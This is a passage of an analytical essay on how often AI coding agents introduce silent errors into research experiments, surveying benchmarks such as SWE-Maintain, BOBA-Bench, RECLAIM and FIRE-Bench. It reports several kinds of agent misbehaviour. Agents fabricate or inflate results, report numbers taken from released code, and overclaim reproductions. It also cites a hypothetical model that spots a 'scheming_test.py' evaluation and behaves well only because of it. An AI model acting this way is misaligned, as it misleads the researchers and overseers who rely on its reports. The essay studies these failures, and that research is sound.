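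Both tools rely on something people already trust. That works well for shared infrastructure, where a faster or larger version should do the same thing as a simpler one. But if the single-GPU program contains the same misunderstanding, TTrace will report that everything matches. TTrace would not warn the researcher whose scoring code drops unreadable answers, and TrainCheck probably wouldn't either, since the training itself is fine.

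Deep learning libraries have a similar shortage of oracles. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted silent library bugs into nine types, eight of which have no general test for whether the output is right. Their tool found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, which researchers use to write much of their AI code. Of these bugs, 74% had been there for more than three years, and comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 96%.

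Not all of these faults are obscure. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, examined 296 issues that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them, the compiler, which rewrites a model's code to make it faster, had made the model give wrong outputs without warning. One such bug kept the language model OLMo from learning properly.

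These studies show that skilled people make silent errors and can overlook them for days or years. But none counted how many correct experiments there were for each faulty one, so we can't infer from them how often a typical experiment goes wrong. They also provide little evidence on whether agents make such mistakes more often than people. That requires evidence from experiments that agents have run. An old bug in PyTorch slows research whoever writes the experiment, so such bugs affect the research speedup only if agents add more of them, or find them faster, than people do.

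### How bugs become false discoveries

Even a modest number of silent errors can do a lot of damage when most ideas don't work. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers test 100 ideas, of which 10 really help, and their experiments detect eight of those 10. The other 90 do nothing, but a few seem to help, either by chance or because of a bug.

| | 5% false alarms | 15% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
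| Real improvements detected | 8 | 8 |
| Useless ideas that seem to help | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| All apparent wins | 12.5 | 21.5 |
| Share of apparent wins that are spurious | 36% | 63% |

If bugs raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, most of the apparent wins are spurious. If the team has time to follow up 12 of them, seven or eight would be real at the lower rate, but only four or five at the higher rate. Writing experiments twice as fast would double the number of apparent wins without changing the share that are real. A team limited by follow-up time would therefore get fewer valid results from faster but buggier code, despite running far more experiments.

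The result depends heavily on how many of the ideas help. If 30 of the 100 do and the experiments detect 24 of them, the spurious share is only 13% at the lower false alarm rate and 30% at the higher one. A team making well-understood improvements would therefore be harmed much less than one trying ideas that are unlikely to work.

The calculation also leaves out bugs that make good ideas look ineffective. If such bugs reduced the number of real improvements the team detected from eight to six, the team would lose a quarter of its discoveries.

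Rerunning an apparent win guards against chance better than it guards against bugs. Suppose 5 of the 15 percentage points come from chance and 10 from bugs. Then 4.5 of the false alarms are chance results and nine come from bugs. If the team reruns the same code with different random numbers, nearly all the chance results disappear, but the nine from bugs reappear because the bugs are still in the code. With the same 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, 6.4 of the eight real improvements show up again, so the spurious share of apparent wins falls only from 63% to 59%.

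Suppose someone rewrites each experiment from scratch, with the same false alarm rate but unrelated mistakes. Only about two of the 13.5 false alarms recur, and the spurious share falls to 24%. Agents make this repetition much easier. But the mistakes in the second version have to differ from those in the first, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same weights and training may produce more closely related work than different people would.

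The best argument against these numbers is that many silent errors don't change the conclusion. A researcher usually compares a new method with an existing one, and if a bug makes both slightly worse, the better method may still score higher. Karpathy's network with the mislabelled mirror images worked fairly well, so someone comparing two designs for it could easily choose the right one.

A bug creates a false discovery when it affects the two sides of a comparison differently, and such differences can be hard to foresee. For example, a new method's only real benefit might be that it saves memory. It would need fewer micro-batches than the old method, so before 2024 the gradient accumulation bug would have affected it less. In Unsloth's tests, more micro-batches always meant a higher training loss. The new method could therefore have shown a lower loss and seemed to help the model learn,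 even though the bug caused the difference.

### Whether later experiments correct the mistakes

Researchers don't have to get every experiment right, because they build on one another's work. If a spurious improvement goes into the next model and that model is no better, somebody will probably ask why. Bowkis and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about errors that nobody detects, acknowledge that in most fields later research or the behavior of real systems often reveals mistakes that one experiment missed. They add that this works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology.

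Most research on making models more capable is closer to the first kind. Researchers train a model, measure it on a benchmark, change the training and measure it again. An idea that only seemed to work in a small experiment is tested again in larger ones, often by different people using different code. This is a good reason to think that silent errors will delay capabilities research more than they mislead it. The delay still reduces the research speedup, especially if researchers find the error only after a training run that takes weeks. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) warn in *TrainVerify* that such bugs can waste millions of GPU hours.

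Researchers check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. When a promising idea fails, they go back through the code to find out why, but if it succeeds, they are more likely to write it up. Suppose 20 experiments each contain one bug, and 10 of the bugs make the result look better while 10 make it look worse. If researchers find eight of the bugs that made results look worse but only two of those that made them look better, eight flattering errors and two unflattering ones will remain. This selective checking makes the results too optimistic overall, even though the bugs were evenly split at first.

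The numbers are again invented, and it is uncertain how unevenly people check results. The gradient accumulation bug at least fits the pattern. It raised the loss, and people looked for the reason. If it had lowered the loss by the same amount, they might well have assumed that micro-batches gave a small advantage.

Careful researchers know about this habit and can ask for a second implementation before they believe a good result. Competition also helps, because rival teams have reason to doubt each other's breakthroughs. But rivals can't check an improvement that a company keeps to itself. And a small false gain may never be important enough for anyone to test separately, so it stays in the training code as a setting that people believe is useful.

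Bowkis and colleagues make an exception for alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Researchers can't safely release a very capable model to find out whether it would cause serious harm. If a faulty experiment makes the model look safe, a company may deploy it before a later experiment corrects the mistake.

That exception may be too broad. Anthropic replied that some alignment problems, such as deception and jailbreaks, already have public benchmarks, so success there can be judged by an objective measure, with less reliance on fallible human opinion. *Can we safely automate alignment research* also argues that much of the field resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Both points are reasonable for experiments that others can repeat, provided the code that runs the benchmark is correct.

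Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test of whether a model would secretly work against its developers. The agent might name the test file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the name, it may recognize the test and behave well because of it. The program would run normally and report a reassuring score. A human researcher probably wouldn't choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

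## Whether agents are slowed by building on agent-written code

The last claim in the short-lifetime argument is that poor maintainability matters even less if agents make the later edits, which researchers can partly test. If untidy code hinders agents, they should do worse when they build on agent-written code even if it works correctly, whereas if mistakes are the real problem, they should do worse only when that code is wrong.

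Some recent studies test whether agents do worse when they build on agent-written code. They run each later task in a series twice, with the same agent, instructions and tests. One run starts from the code the project's developers had written by that point, and the other from the code the agent wrote for the earlier tasks. Later tasks may be harder than earlier ones, but the task is the same in both runs, so a consistent difference in success must come from the starting code.

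Such a difference can have two causes, code debt and inherited mistakes. Code debt is code that works but is hard to build on, and an inherited mistake is an earlier error that nobody has fixed. A program with five copies of the function that reads dates has code debt, because anyone who changes the date format has to find all five. If the function swaps the day and the month, the next agent also inherits a mistake. Merging the copies would make the program easier to change but wouldn't correct the dates.

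### Three changes in a row

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built a benchmark called SWE-Maintain from 50 open-source Python projects. Each of its 100 episodes consists of three real changes from a project's history, in their original order. For each change, an agent gets a short instruction in a fresh session and succeeds if its code passes hidden tests. Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' own changes and kept only episodes in which the code passed the tests for each change and all earlier ones, except for a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails when an agent builds on its own work, the agent's code is responsible.

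Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted the second and third tasks from both starting points, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs. The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so the later losses are unlikely to be due to luck.

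Pan and colleagues then separated the cases in which the agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests from those in which it didn't.

| Agent's earlier code | Pairs of runs | Change in share solving the new task | Change in share solving it with all earlier tests passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
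| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |
| Passes them and does not already solve the new task | 619 | −1.1 points | +2.7 points |

Weighted by the number of runs, the cases with failing code account for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points. Agents that inherited failing code ended with every test passing in only 1.9% of runs.

The agents did slightly better, if anything, on verified code (code that has passed hidden or independent tests of everything asked for so far) than on the developers' code. On the stricter measure, which also requires the earlier tests to pass, their advantage was 2.7 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1, so Pan and colleagues rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point. For the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so code debt may still have made the agents slightly less successful.

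The verified cases are also easier than the rest. When agents started from the developers' code, they passed all the tests in 54% of the verified cases, compared with 24% of the cases in which the agents' own code was already failing. Each comparison is still fair because it uses the same task. But if code debt mainly causes trouble in difficult projects, this analysis would tend to miss it, because agents seldom complete the earlier tasks in those projects without a mistake.

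When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code. This suggests that messiness adds almost no time when an agent edits working code, compared with the 10 minutes per edit in the earlier break-even calculation, and that the harm comes from tasks that fail.

In one episode, an agent had to add a function that reads a set of code changes from a string. It split the string into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to make another part of the library accept strings, and the agent copied its own faulty method. When the same agent started this second task from the developers' code instead, it used a correct method and passed.

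The other episode is a real case of code debt. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had dropped a name the library used. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines the task needed. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. But the project later added code that relied on the developer's definition, so 8 of 10 tests for an unrelated task failed in the agent's version. A maintainer might well have rejected the agent's narrow fix at the start. None of the structural properties that Pan and colleagues measured, such as the size or complexity of the earlier change, predicted when agents would fail only on their own code, but there were just 36 such failures.

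### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, followed agents for longer. Their BOBA-Bench contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation on the code left by the previous one, and the agent never learns whether it passed the hidden tests. Ten models completed about 95% of requests one at a time, but on average only 51% of their chains ended with every test passing.

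That looks like a collapse, but small risks add up over 20 requests. If each one succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The agents completed 39% of chains without a single failure, and they had broken and later repaired most of the other chains they completed. The low completion rate therefore isn't evidence that the code became harder to work with.

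To test that, Cuadron and Gupta had agents retry each request until their code passed the hidden tests. The agents then attempted the next request, starting either from this verified code or from the developers' code. Across 11 models, success averaged 1 point lower on agent code, with individual models ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 higher. The gap was statistically significant for only three models, and it didn't grow consistently as the chains of requests got longer.

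Even a gap of 1 percentage point could matter in code that people keep for years. If the success rate fell from 95% to 94%, the chance of 20 successes in a row would fall from 36% to 29%. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap, with a failure rate of 5.2% on human code and 8.8% on its own. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 had a gap of just 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. As in SWE-Maintain, this comparison leaves out the hardest projects, because agents never produced a verified starting point for 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model.

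Unnoticed mistakes did much more damage. Cuadron and Gupta let agents continue after they had wrongly reported a request as complete. The agents failed the next request 18 percentage points more often, on average, than they did after a success, even counting only that request's own tests. This is partly because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. To account for that, Cuadron and Gupta also had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code.

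| Model | Failure rate on developers' code | Failure rate after one unnoticed mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 points |

The interval for Fable 5 includes zero, but those for the other two models don't. An unnoticed mistake therefore seems to lower performance by about 9 to 19 points, compared with about 1 point for building on verified agent code. When an agent learned of its failure and repaired the mistake, the next request failed no more often than it did on verified code. This suggests that the mistake itself caused the extra failures, although the mistakes that agents repaired may have been the least harmful ones to begin with.

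Without such a message, agents seldom fixed earlier errors in later work. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again. People who expect later research to correct earlier errors can't assume that agents will do so just by continuing to work on the same code.

Some of these mistakes are debatable. When an AI judge re-examined suspicious cases, it blamed the hidden tests for 795 of 4,787 failures, because they conflicted with the written request or were stricter than it. An agent that understands a feature differently from the developers may fail their tests again on the next request, even if its version is sensible. This probably makes the harm from inherited mistakes look somewhat larger than it is, but we can't tell how much larger.

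In 38.5% of the chains that went wrong, the first failure came when an agent added a feature that worked but broke something older. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which are functions that modify other functions, so that programmers could combine them. It searched the project's history for earlier behavior to preserve, saw that the decorators were new, decided there was nothing to preserve and redesigned them. But it had added the decorators itself in an earlier conversation, and two of the tests for that work failed after the redesign.

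Keeping tests with the code helps prevent this. When Cuadron and Gupta put the tests for earlier requests in the project, where agents could run them, success rates rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean data. The improvement was about the same on human and agent code. METR's reviewers ignored missing tests, so the merge gap doesn't reflect them, even though tests seem to matter more to agents than tidiness does.

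### Asking another agent to check

Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions in BOBA-Bench, but submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%). An agent that has misunderstood a request can easily write tests with the same misunderstanding.

A second agent did little better. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them correct and half wrong, and could write and run their own tests. They judged 53% correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each GPT model was more lenient with its own work, accepting 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of those by other models.

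This test was unusually hard because another agent had already submitted every wrong implementation as finished. Agents presumably fix many obvious bugs before they submit, so reviewers saw mainly the errors that remained. Some of the disputed hidden tests may also have counted reasonable code as wrong. The 53% therefore probably understates how well agents review ordinary code. But the result is discouraging for catching mistakes that the author has missed, which matter most to people worried about silent errors.

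### The evidence for code debt

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger disadvantage from building on agent code. Its method, CodeThread, removes the contents of a few functions from a real project and has an agent rewrite them from a description. The new versions must pass the project's existing tests. The same agent then tries to resolve a real issue that depends on those functions, once with its own versions and once with the human ones.

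In 16 comparisons, covering four models on four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12, better in three and the same in one. The biggest drop, 13.1 points, was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. In the pooled results, agents resolved 53% of issues on human code and 48% on agent code. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because in the 454 cases where an agent succeeded on only one version, it succeeded on the human version 64% of the time.

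Standard maintainability metrics, such as the length and complexity of the rewritten functions, did not predict which version would do better. But when the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high.

Such a change can later cause a silent error. Suppose a training program reads the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, from a settings file, and a researcher has misspelled the setting's name. The original function stops with an error message, but the agent's version uses a default value without warning, and the experiment runs with the wrong learning rate. If the name is spelled correctly in every test, both versions pass. This example is invented, but substituting a default for missing data is one of the changes Patel and colleagues looked for.

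To that extent, CodeThread agrees with the other two studies, because the agent's code had errors that the tests didn't cover. But such errors explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had a model examine 262 cases that failed on agent code but succeeded on the human version. The model attributed 54 of them (21%) to a change in the function's behavior and 74% to other causes.

Many of those other failures may be due to chance, since each agent had only one attempt on each version. Agents succeeded only on the human version about 292 times and only on their own about 162 times. If chance explains about 162 of the failures on each version, about 130 failures on the agents' own version remain, and the 54 traced failures would account for two fifths of them. By this crude estimate, the other three fifths could be due to code debt that standard metrics don't detect.

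Differences in method may also explain why the gap is larger than in BOBA-Bench. The models are older and include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Many of the projects are large and well established, whereas half of BOBA-Bench's projects started with 424 lines of code or fewer. The second task always depends on the functions that the agent rewrote, while later requests in the other benchmarks sometimes have little to do with earlier ones.

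The hidden tests may also favor human code, because developers wrote them with their own code in mind. Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains for this reason, after a model failed a test when it started from its own code but passed when it started from the developers'. This makes the benchmark fairer, but code debt would produce the same pattern, so they may have removed some real cases of debt and made the gap in BOBA-Bench too small. CodeThread has no such filter, so its gap may be too large.

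Code debt therefore probably lowers agents' scores by zero to 5 points per task, and by close to zero for the newest models on small projects. An unnoticed mistake seems to lower scores considerably more.

### Code that gets messier

Agents' code gets messier as they extend it. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents write a program from scratch and then add features to it in stages. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. It specifies only what each program should do, so agents have to choose the structure themselves.

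Orlanski and colleagues measure verbosity as the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. They also measure erosion, which is high when a few complicated functions hold most of a program's complexity. Each function gets a "mass" that depends on the number of independent paths through it, *C*, and its number of lines, *L*:

mass = *C* × √*L*

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program consists of 10 functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each, their combined mass is 160, so erosion is 200 ÷ 360, or 56%.

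Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On average, agents' code scored 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python projects. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent kept adding near-identical branches.

The share of stages on which agents passed the core tests also fell, from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The later stages may be harder, and no agent attempted them from clean code, so this fall can't be attributed to messy code. The closest thing to an experiment on messiness was telling agents to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages on which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. That share fell slightly for GPT-5.4 and stayed the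 same for GPT-5.3 Codex.

The extra instructions may have distracted the agents from the task, which could have hidden a benefit from cleaner code. Still, Orlanski and colleagues provide good evidence that agents write messy code but little evidence that the mess causes their failures.

### From software projects to research code

For experiment code, these results mostly support the short-lifetime argument. A researcher who asks an agent to change a working script a few times should lose very little to untidy code.

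The effect in shared infrastructure is less clear. The median project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, far fewer than a training framework. The chains contain three or 20 changes, while the shared library in the earlier break-even example had 300. CodeThread used larger, more established projects and found the largest negative effect, so code debt might slow agents more in an AI company's main codebase than it did in the other two benchmarks.

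The reassuring results apply only to verified code, and researchers often can't tell whether theirs qualifies. In SWE-Maintain, 68% of the later tasks started from agent code that already failed an earlier test. A researcher would notice some of these failures, such as when the agent had produced no usable change. But in 38% of the failing cases, the code ran and behaved incorrectly. These cases make up about a quarter of all the later tasks, and they might have gone unnoticed without the hidden tests. The rate would probably be lower with the strongest models, which the study didn't use.

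None of these benchmarks includes AI experiments, where a mistake can do harm that success rates would miss. In the earlier example, scoring code wrongly leaves out unreadable answers. An agent could easily add a second set of questions to that program and pass every test of the new feature. A benchmark would count this as a success even though the researcher would now have two wrong scores.

The studies also don't measure how hard agent code is for people to work with. Patel and colleagues considered having human developers build on it, but they would have had to recruit many of them. If a researcher needs an hour to check an agent's script when a clearer one would take 20 minutes, the researcher loses 40 minutes even if no agent has trouble editing the script.

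## How often AI-run experiments are silently wrong

Experiments rarely come with hidden tests like those in the studies of agents building on their own code, so researchers have to count errors in other ways. Some compare an agent's code with the paper the agent wrote about it. Others give the agent a question that someone has already answered and check whether it gets the same answer.

Both methods find more than coding mistakes. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises accuracy from 70% to 74%, but the method is actually useless. The report could be wrong for several reasons:

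- A bug in the scoring code inflated the new method's score.
- The agent never ran the experiment and made up the 74%.
- The agent deliberately planned to train the new method for longer than the old one, so the comparison was unfair.
- The method did better on one dataset out of five by luck, and the agent wrote that it works in general.

An AI-run experiment can be silently wrong because of a bug, fabrication, weak design or wrong interpretation. Only bugs are a code quality problem, and flawless code would not prevent the others. Most studies of these experiments count several of these causes together, so their overall error rates overstate how often the code is at fault.

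### Code that doesn't match the report

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) audited the output of AutoSOTA, an automated research system that tries to beat the best published results in machine learning. Each of AutoSOTA's 188 public repositories is supposed to contain an agent's report, code and results. The researchers excluded 92 repositories they couldn't check, mostly because a dataset or trained model was missing. Three Claude models searched the other 96 for places where the code contradicted the report. Three of the researchers then checked every contradiction the models reported, and the team also inspected the repositories where the models had found none.

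They found at least one inconsistency in 28 of the 96 repositories, or 29%.

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| The code does something substantially different from the described method | 10 |
| Test data or answers leak into training or tuning | 7 |
| Reported settings are missing from the code or differ from it | 4 |
| Part of the described method is missing from the code | 4 |
| Part of the method is in the code but never takes effect | 1 |
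| The code contains the results instead of computing them | 1 |
| Other problems, mainly poor documentation | 6 |

The more serious problems add up to only 27 cases, so at least one of the 28 repositories had nothing worse than a problem from the last row. At most six did. The other 22 to 27 repositories, or 23% to 28%, had a more serious mismatch.

One report on estimating a treatment's effect credited a fall in error, from 0.1829 to 0.1539, to a technique that gives the model each person's estimated chance of receiving the treatment. The code made a different change to the model. The improvement may be real, but a researcher who tried the credited technique elsewhere would be relying on something the agent had never tested.

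Shen and colleagues also ran the code. They reproduced the reported numbers for 33 repositories, but in eight of these the code didn't match the report.

Rerunning the code can't reveal this kind of error because the code does the same thing again. A rerun can confirm that the reported number came from this code, but not that the code carried out the experiment described in the report.

A rerun may not expose a lucky result either. Suppose a useless change leaves a model's true accuracy at 80%, and scores vary by chance between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If an agent trains the model with 20 different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) and keeps the one with the best test score, that score will average about 81.9%. Rerunning the code with the same seed should give the same score. New seeds would expose the luck, but they wouldn't reveal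 that a model had trained on the test questions.

In this sample, a successful rerun was weak evidence that the code matched the report. Of the 33 repositories whose numbers Shen and colleagues could reproduce, 24% had an inconsistency, compared with 32% of the other 63. A failed rerun is also weak evidence of a mismatch. One report gave an image quality score of 32.24, but rerunning the code in the audit gave only 30.66, because a file that should have contained a trained model was a web page.

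The share of results that are wrong could be lower or higher than 29%. It could be lower because an agent may have made a good change to the method and forgotten to describe it. Shen and colleagues suspect that agents often do something similar, changing the code to get a better score and then failing to document the change. The share could be higher because an experiment can be wrong even if the report describes the code perfectly. For example, the scoring program that leaves out unreadable answers would probably pass this audit, unless the report said how to treat them.

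The leakage cases are the clearest evidence of untrustworthy results, and they affect at most 7% of the repositories. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah had already identified data leakage as a hidden pitfall of AI scientist systems in 2025. All the repositories come from one system built to raise benchmark scores, so agents built for other purposes may make different mistakes.

### Coding mistakes and made-up results

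How often a paper disagrees with its own files depends heavily on the agent that wrote it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents do research projects in 13 areas of computer science. Each agent chose an idea, ran experiments and wrote a paper three times per area, producing 117 papers in total. Two of the researchers compared every paper with its code, logs and result files.

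| Problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned work missing or changed | 21% | 18% | 33% |

With 39 papers per agent, the first row corresponds to 2, 12 and 30 papers. A paper counts as a mismatch if its numbers differ from the recorded results or it describes something the code doesn't do.

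Most of the examples Zhang and colleagues describe are not bugs. In one project, the program ran as written, but Kimi Code had put the desired results into it and generated "measurements" by picking random numbers close to them. In a paper about compilers, Claude Code claimed to have used 87 test programs, but its files supported only 20. This could be an honest mistake, but Zhang and colleagues think agents sometimes inflate their claims when their experiments produce weak results.

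Codex's 5% is encouraging evidence of honest reporting, but not of bug-free code. If a scoring function miscalculates accuracy, the same wrong number goes into the results file and the paper, so the two agree. Codex also made fewer claims that could be false. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per project, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often described its work as a pilot study. The drawback was weak design, with too little evidence in 41% of its papers.

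More computing power didn't fix this. When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex eight faster processors instead of one for the projects that needed them, the average review score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26 out of 10. The reviewers were AI agents that could see the code and logs. Asking for clearer functions in code review wouldn't improve any of these papers much, and tests would help only if the agent ran the experiments it described.

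### Repeating experiments with known answers

When an agent repeats a published experiment, comparing its result with the published one can reveal bugs that checking the agent's paper against its files would miss. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, they chose one result to reproduce and decided in advance what would count as success. The agents knew the target number but had to work out the experiment's settings from the paper.

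For about a third of the papers, the original researchers had released their code, data and trained models. For another third, the agent had to train the model itself, and for the rest it had to write the code too. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the attempts by tracing every reported number back to the run that produced it. Three people also graded the attempts, one person per attempt, and agreed fairly well with Claude about which had succeeded.

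The agents reproduced 73 of 400 results (18%). They succeeded 23% of the time when everything was available and 10% when they had to write the code. Another language model read the record of each run and chose the main reason for its outcome.

| Outcome | All runs | Two weaker agents | Two stronger agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 | 23 | 49 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 | 23 | 53 |
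| Wrote the method without checking it against the paper | 63 | 43 | 20 |
| Measured the wrong model, data or scale | 38 | 17 | 21 |
| Ran a different experiment | 46 | 27 | 19 |
| Reported a number that came with the released code | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Produced no valid number | 68 | 50 | 18 |
| No reason given | 28 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The table has 72 successes instead of 73 because the model filed one successful run under "measured the wrong model, data or scale".

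Many of the failures in the 82% failure rate would not mislead anyone, because a researcher usually knows that an experiment has failed when the agent produces no valid number. The failures closest to silent coding mistakes are the 63 runs with unchecked code and the 38 that measured the wrong thing, which together make up 101 of the 400 runs, or 25%. Not all of these are the agent's fault, since a paper may leave out a detail needed to write the code. For seven papers, the released model had a setting that differed from the one in the paper.

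In one of the unchecked runs, the agent reimplemented a standard method that the paper used as a baseline. Its version reached only 54.21% accuracy, compared with 61.4% in the paper. That gap was a strong sign that something was wrong, but the agent still built the new method on top of this baseline, and the result was 40.82%, far below the target of 65.9%. Someone testing a new idea with the same code might have had no published target and could easily have concluded that the idea didn't work.

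The other failures are harder to blame on code. In one run, an agent tested the wrong version of a method because it was easier to write, which was a bad choice of experiment however good the code was. Reporting a number that came with the released code, after getting a worse one, is closer to fabrication. Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate the agent's mistakes from chance and hardware differences in the 76 runs that followed the procedure faithfully but missed the target.

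The agents were also unreliable at judging their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 73. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, reporting 19 when the grader confirmed 27. The other three agents claimed 109 and had 46 confirmed, so at least 63 of the 128 claims were wrong. This is worrying because the agents had the number they were supposed to get, which researchers usually don't have when they try something new.

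Some runs that failed visibly also contained silent errors. In a robotics project, two incompatible software packages broke the data conversion program without producing an error message. The agent trained a model on the faulty data and discovered the problem only after more than 230 rounds of work. It never got a valid result, but if it had stopped earlier, it could have reported a low score as a real finding.

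### Understanding the method and getting it right

Agents often describe a method correctly but implement it incorrectly. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce numerical results from 30 physics papers, writing all the code themselves. Physicists had first reproduced each result and supplied their own code, the correct output and a detailed marking scheme. An AI grader used these to score each agent, averaging over three attempts per paper.

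The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for producing everything the task asked for and 78% for understanding the method, but only 43% for the correctness of its code and 21% for the accuracy of its data. Someone who checked only that the files were there and the explanation made sense would have greatly overrated the work.

Qiu and colleagues set a strict standard for full success, a score above 90% in every category, and no agent met it on any paper. The scores include partial credit, so 21% does not mean that 79% of the numbers were wrong. Some failures were honest coding mistakes, such as incorrect formulas, but in others agents invented output to fill the required files. Physics simulations differ from most AI experiments, although both involve turning a written method into code whose output can look plausible when it is wrong.

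### Wrong designs and wrong conclusions

When agents also have to design the experiment, coding often isn't the main problem. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents questions from 30 published studies of language models but withheld the original designs and answers. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end. The earlier *EXP-Bench* also withheld the paper but gave agents an outline of the method and some starter code.

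Each agent attempted each question three times, designing and running its own experiments and writing a conclusion. A language model then split each conclusion into separate claims and compared them with the published findings. Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did best. About 52% of its claims matched the published findings, and it recovered about 48% of those findings. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so newer agents would probably do better.

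The same agent could also give very different answers to the same question. On one task, Claude Code's average score was 66.7 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect attempts and one complete failure would give. A researcher who asked only once could have received either a perfect answer or a failed one.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to suggest the stage where each wrong or missing claim originated, then checked its suggestions by hand. Most errors came from planning the research or drawing conclusions, rather than from writing or running the code. In one task, the agents had to test whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for patients of some races. The original researchers had removed every clue about race from the patients' notes before adding a single race label, so that only the label differed. Wang and colleagues report that the agents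 didn't remove the clues, which makes the comparison unreliable however good the code is.

That explanation doesn't fit every attempt. In one run, printed in an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper, the agent did report removing the clues. It created five versions of the notes for each of 100 patients, differing only in the race label, but its program could read only 182 of GPT-3.5's 500 answers. If the unreadable answers were spread at random, a given pair of race labels could be compared for only about 13 of the 100 patients. The agent mentioned the missing data but still concluded that GPT-3.5 showed no bias, contrary to the published finding. This apparently wrong conclusion began with answers that the code couldn't read.

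Differences in the tasks explain much of why *PRBench* found such poor code while *FIRE-Bench* found mainly poor planning. The physics papers in *PRBench* gave agents the design and left them to write difficult simulations, whereas many questions in *FIRE-Bench* required only a fairly simple program that asked a language model questions and scored the answers. When Wang and colleagues added tasks about neural networks that needed more computing, more of the failures came from writing and running the code. Some of those failures were visible because the agent ran out of time.

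AI companies do both kinds of work. Quickly testing how a model responds to different prompts is more like the work in *FIRE-Bench*, so better planning would probably prevent more errors than better code. Coding a new training method from a description is more like the work in *RECLAIM* or *PRBench*, where small differences between the description and the code can ruin the result.

### A rough rate for coding mistakes

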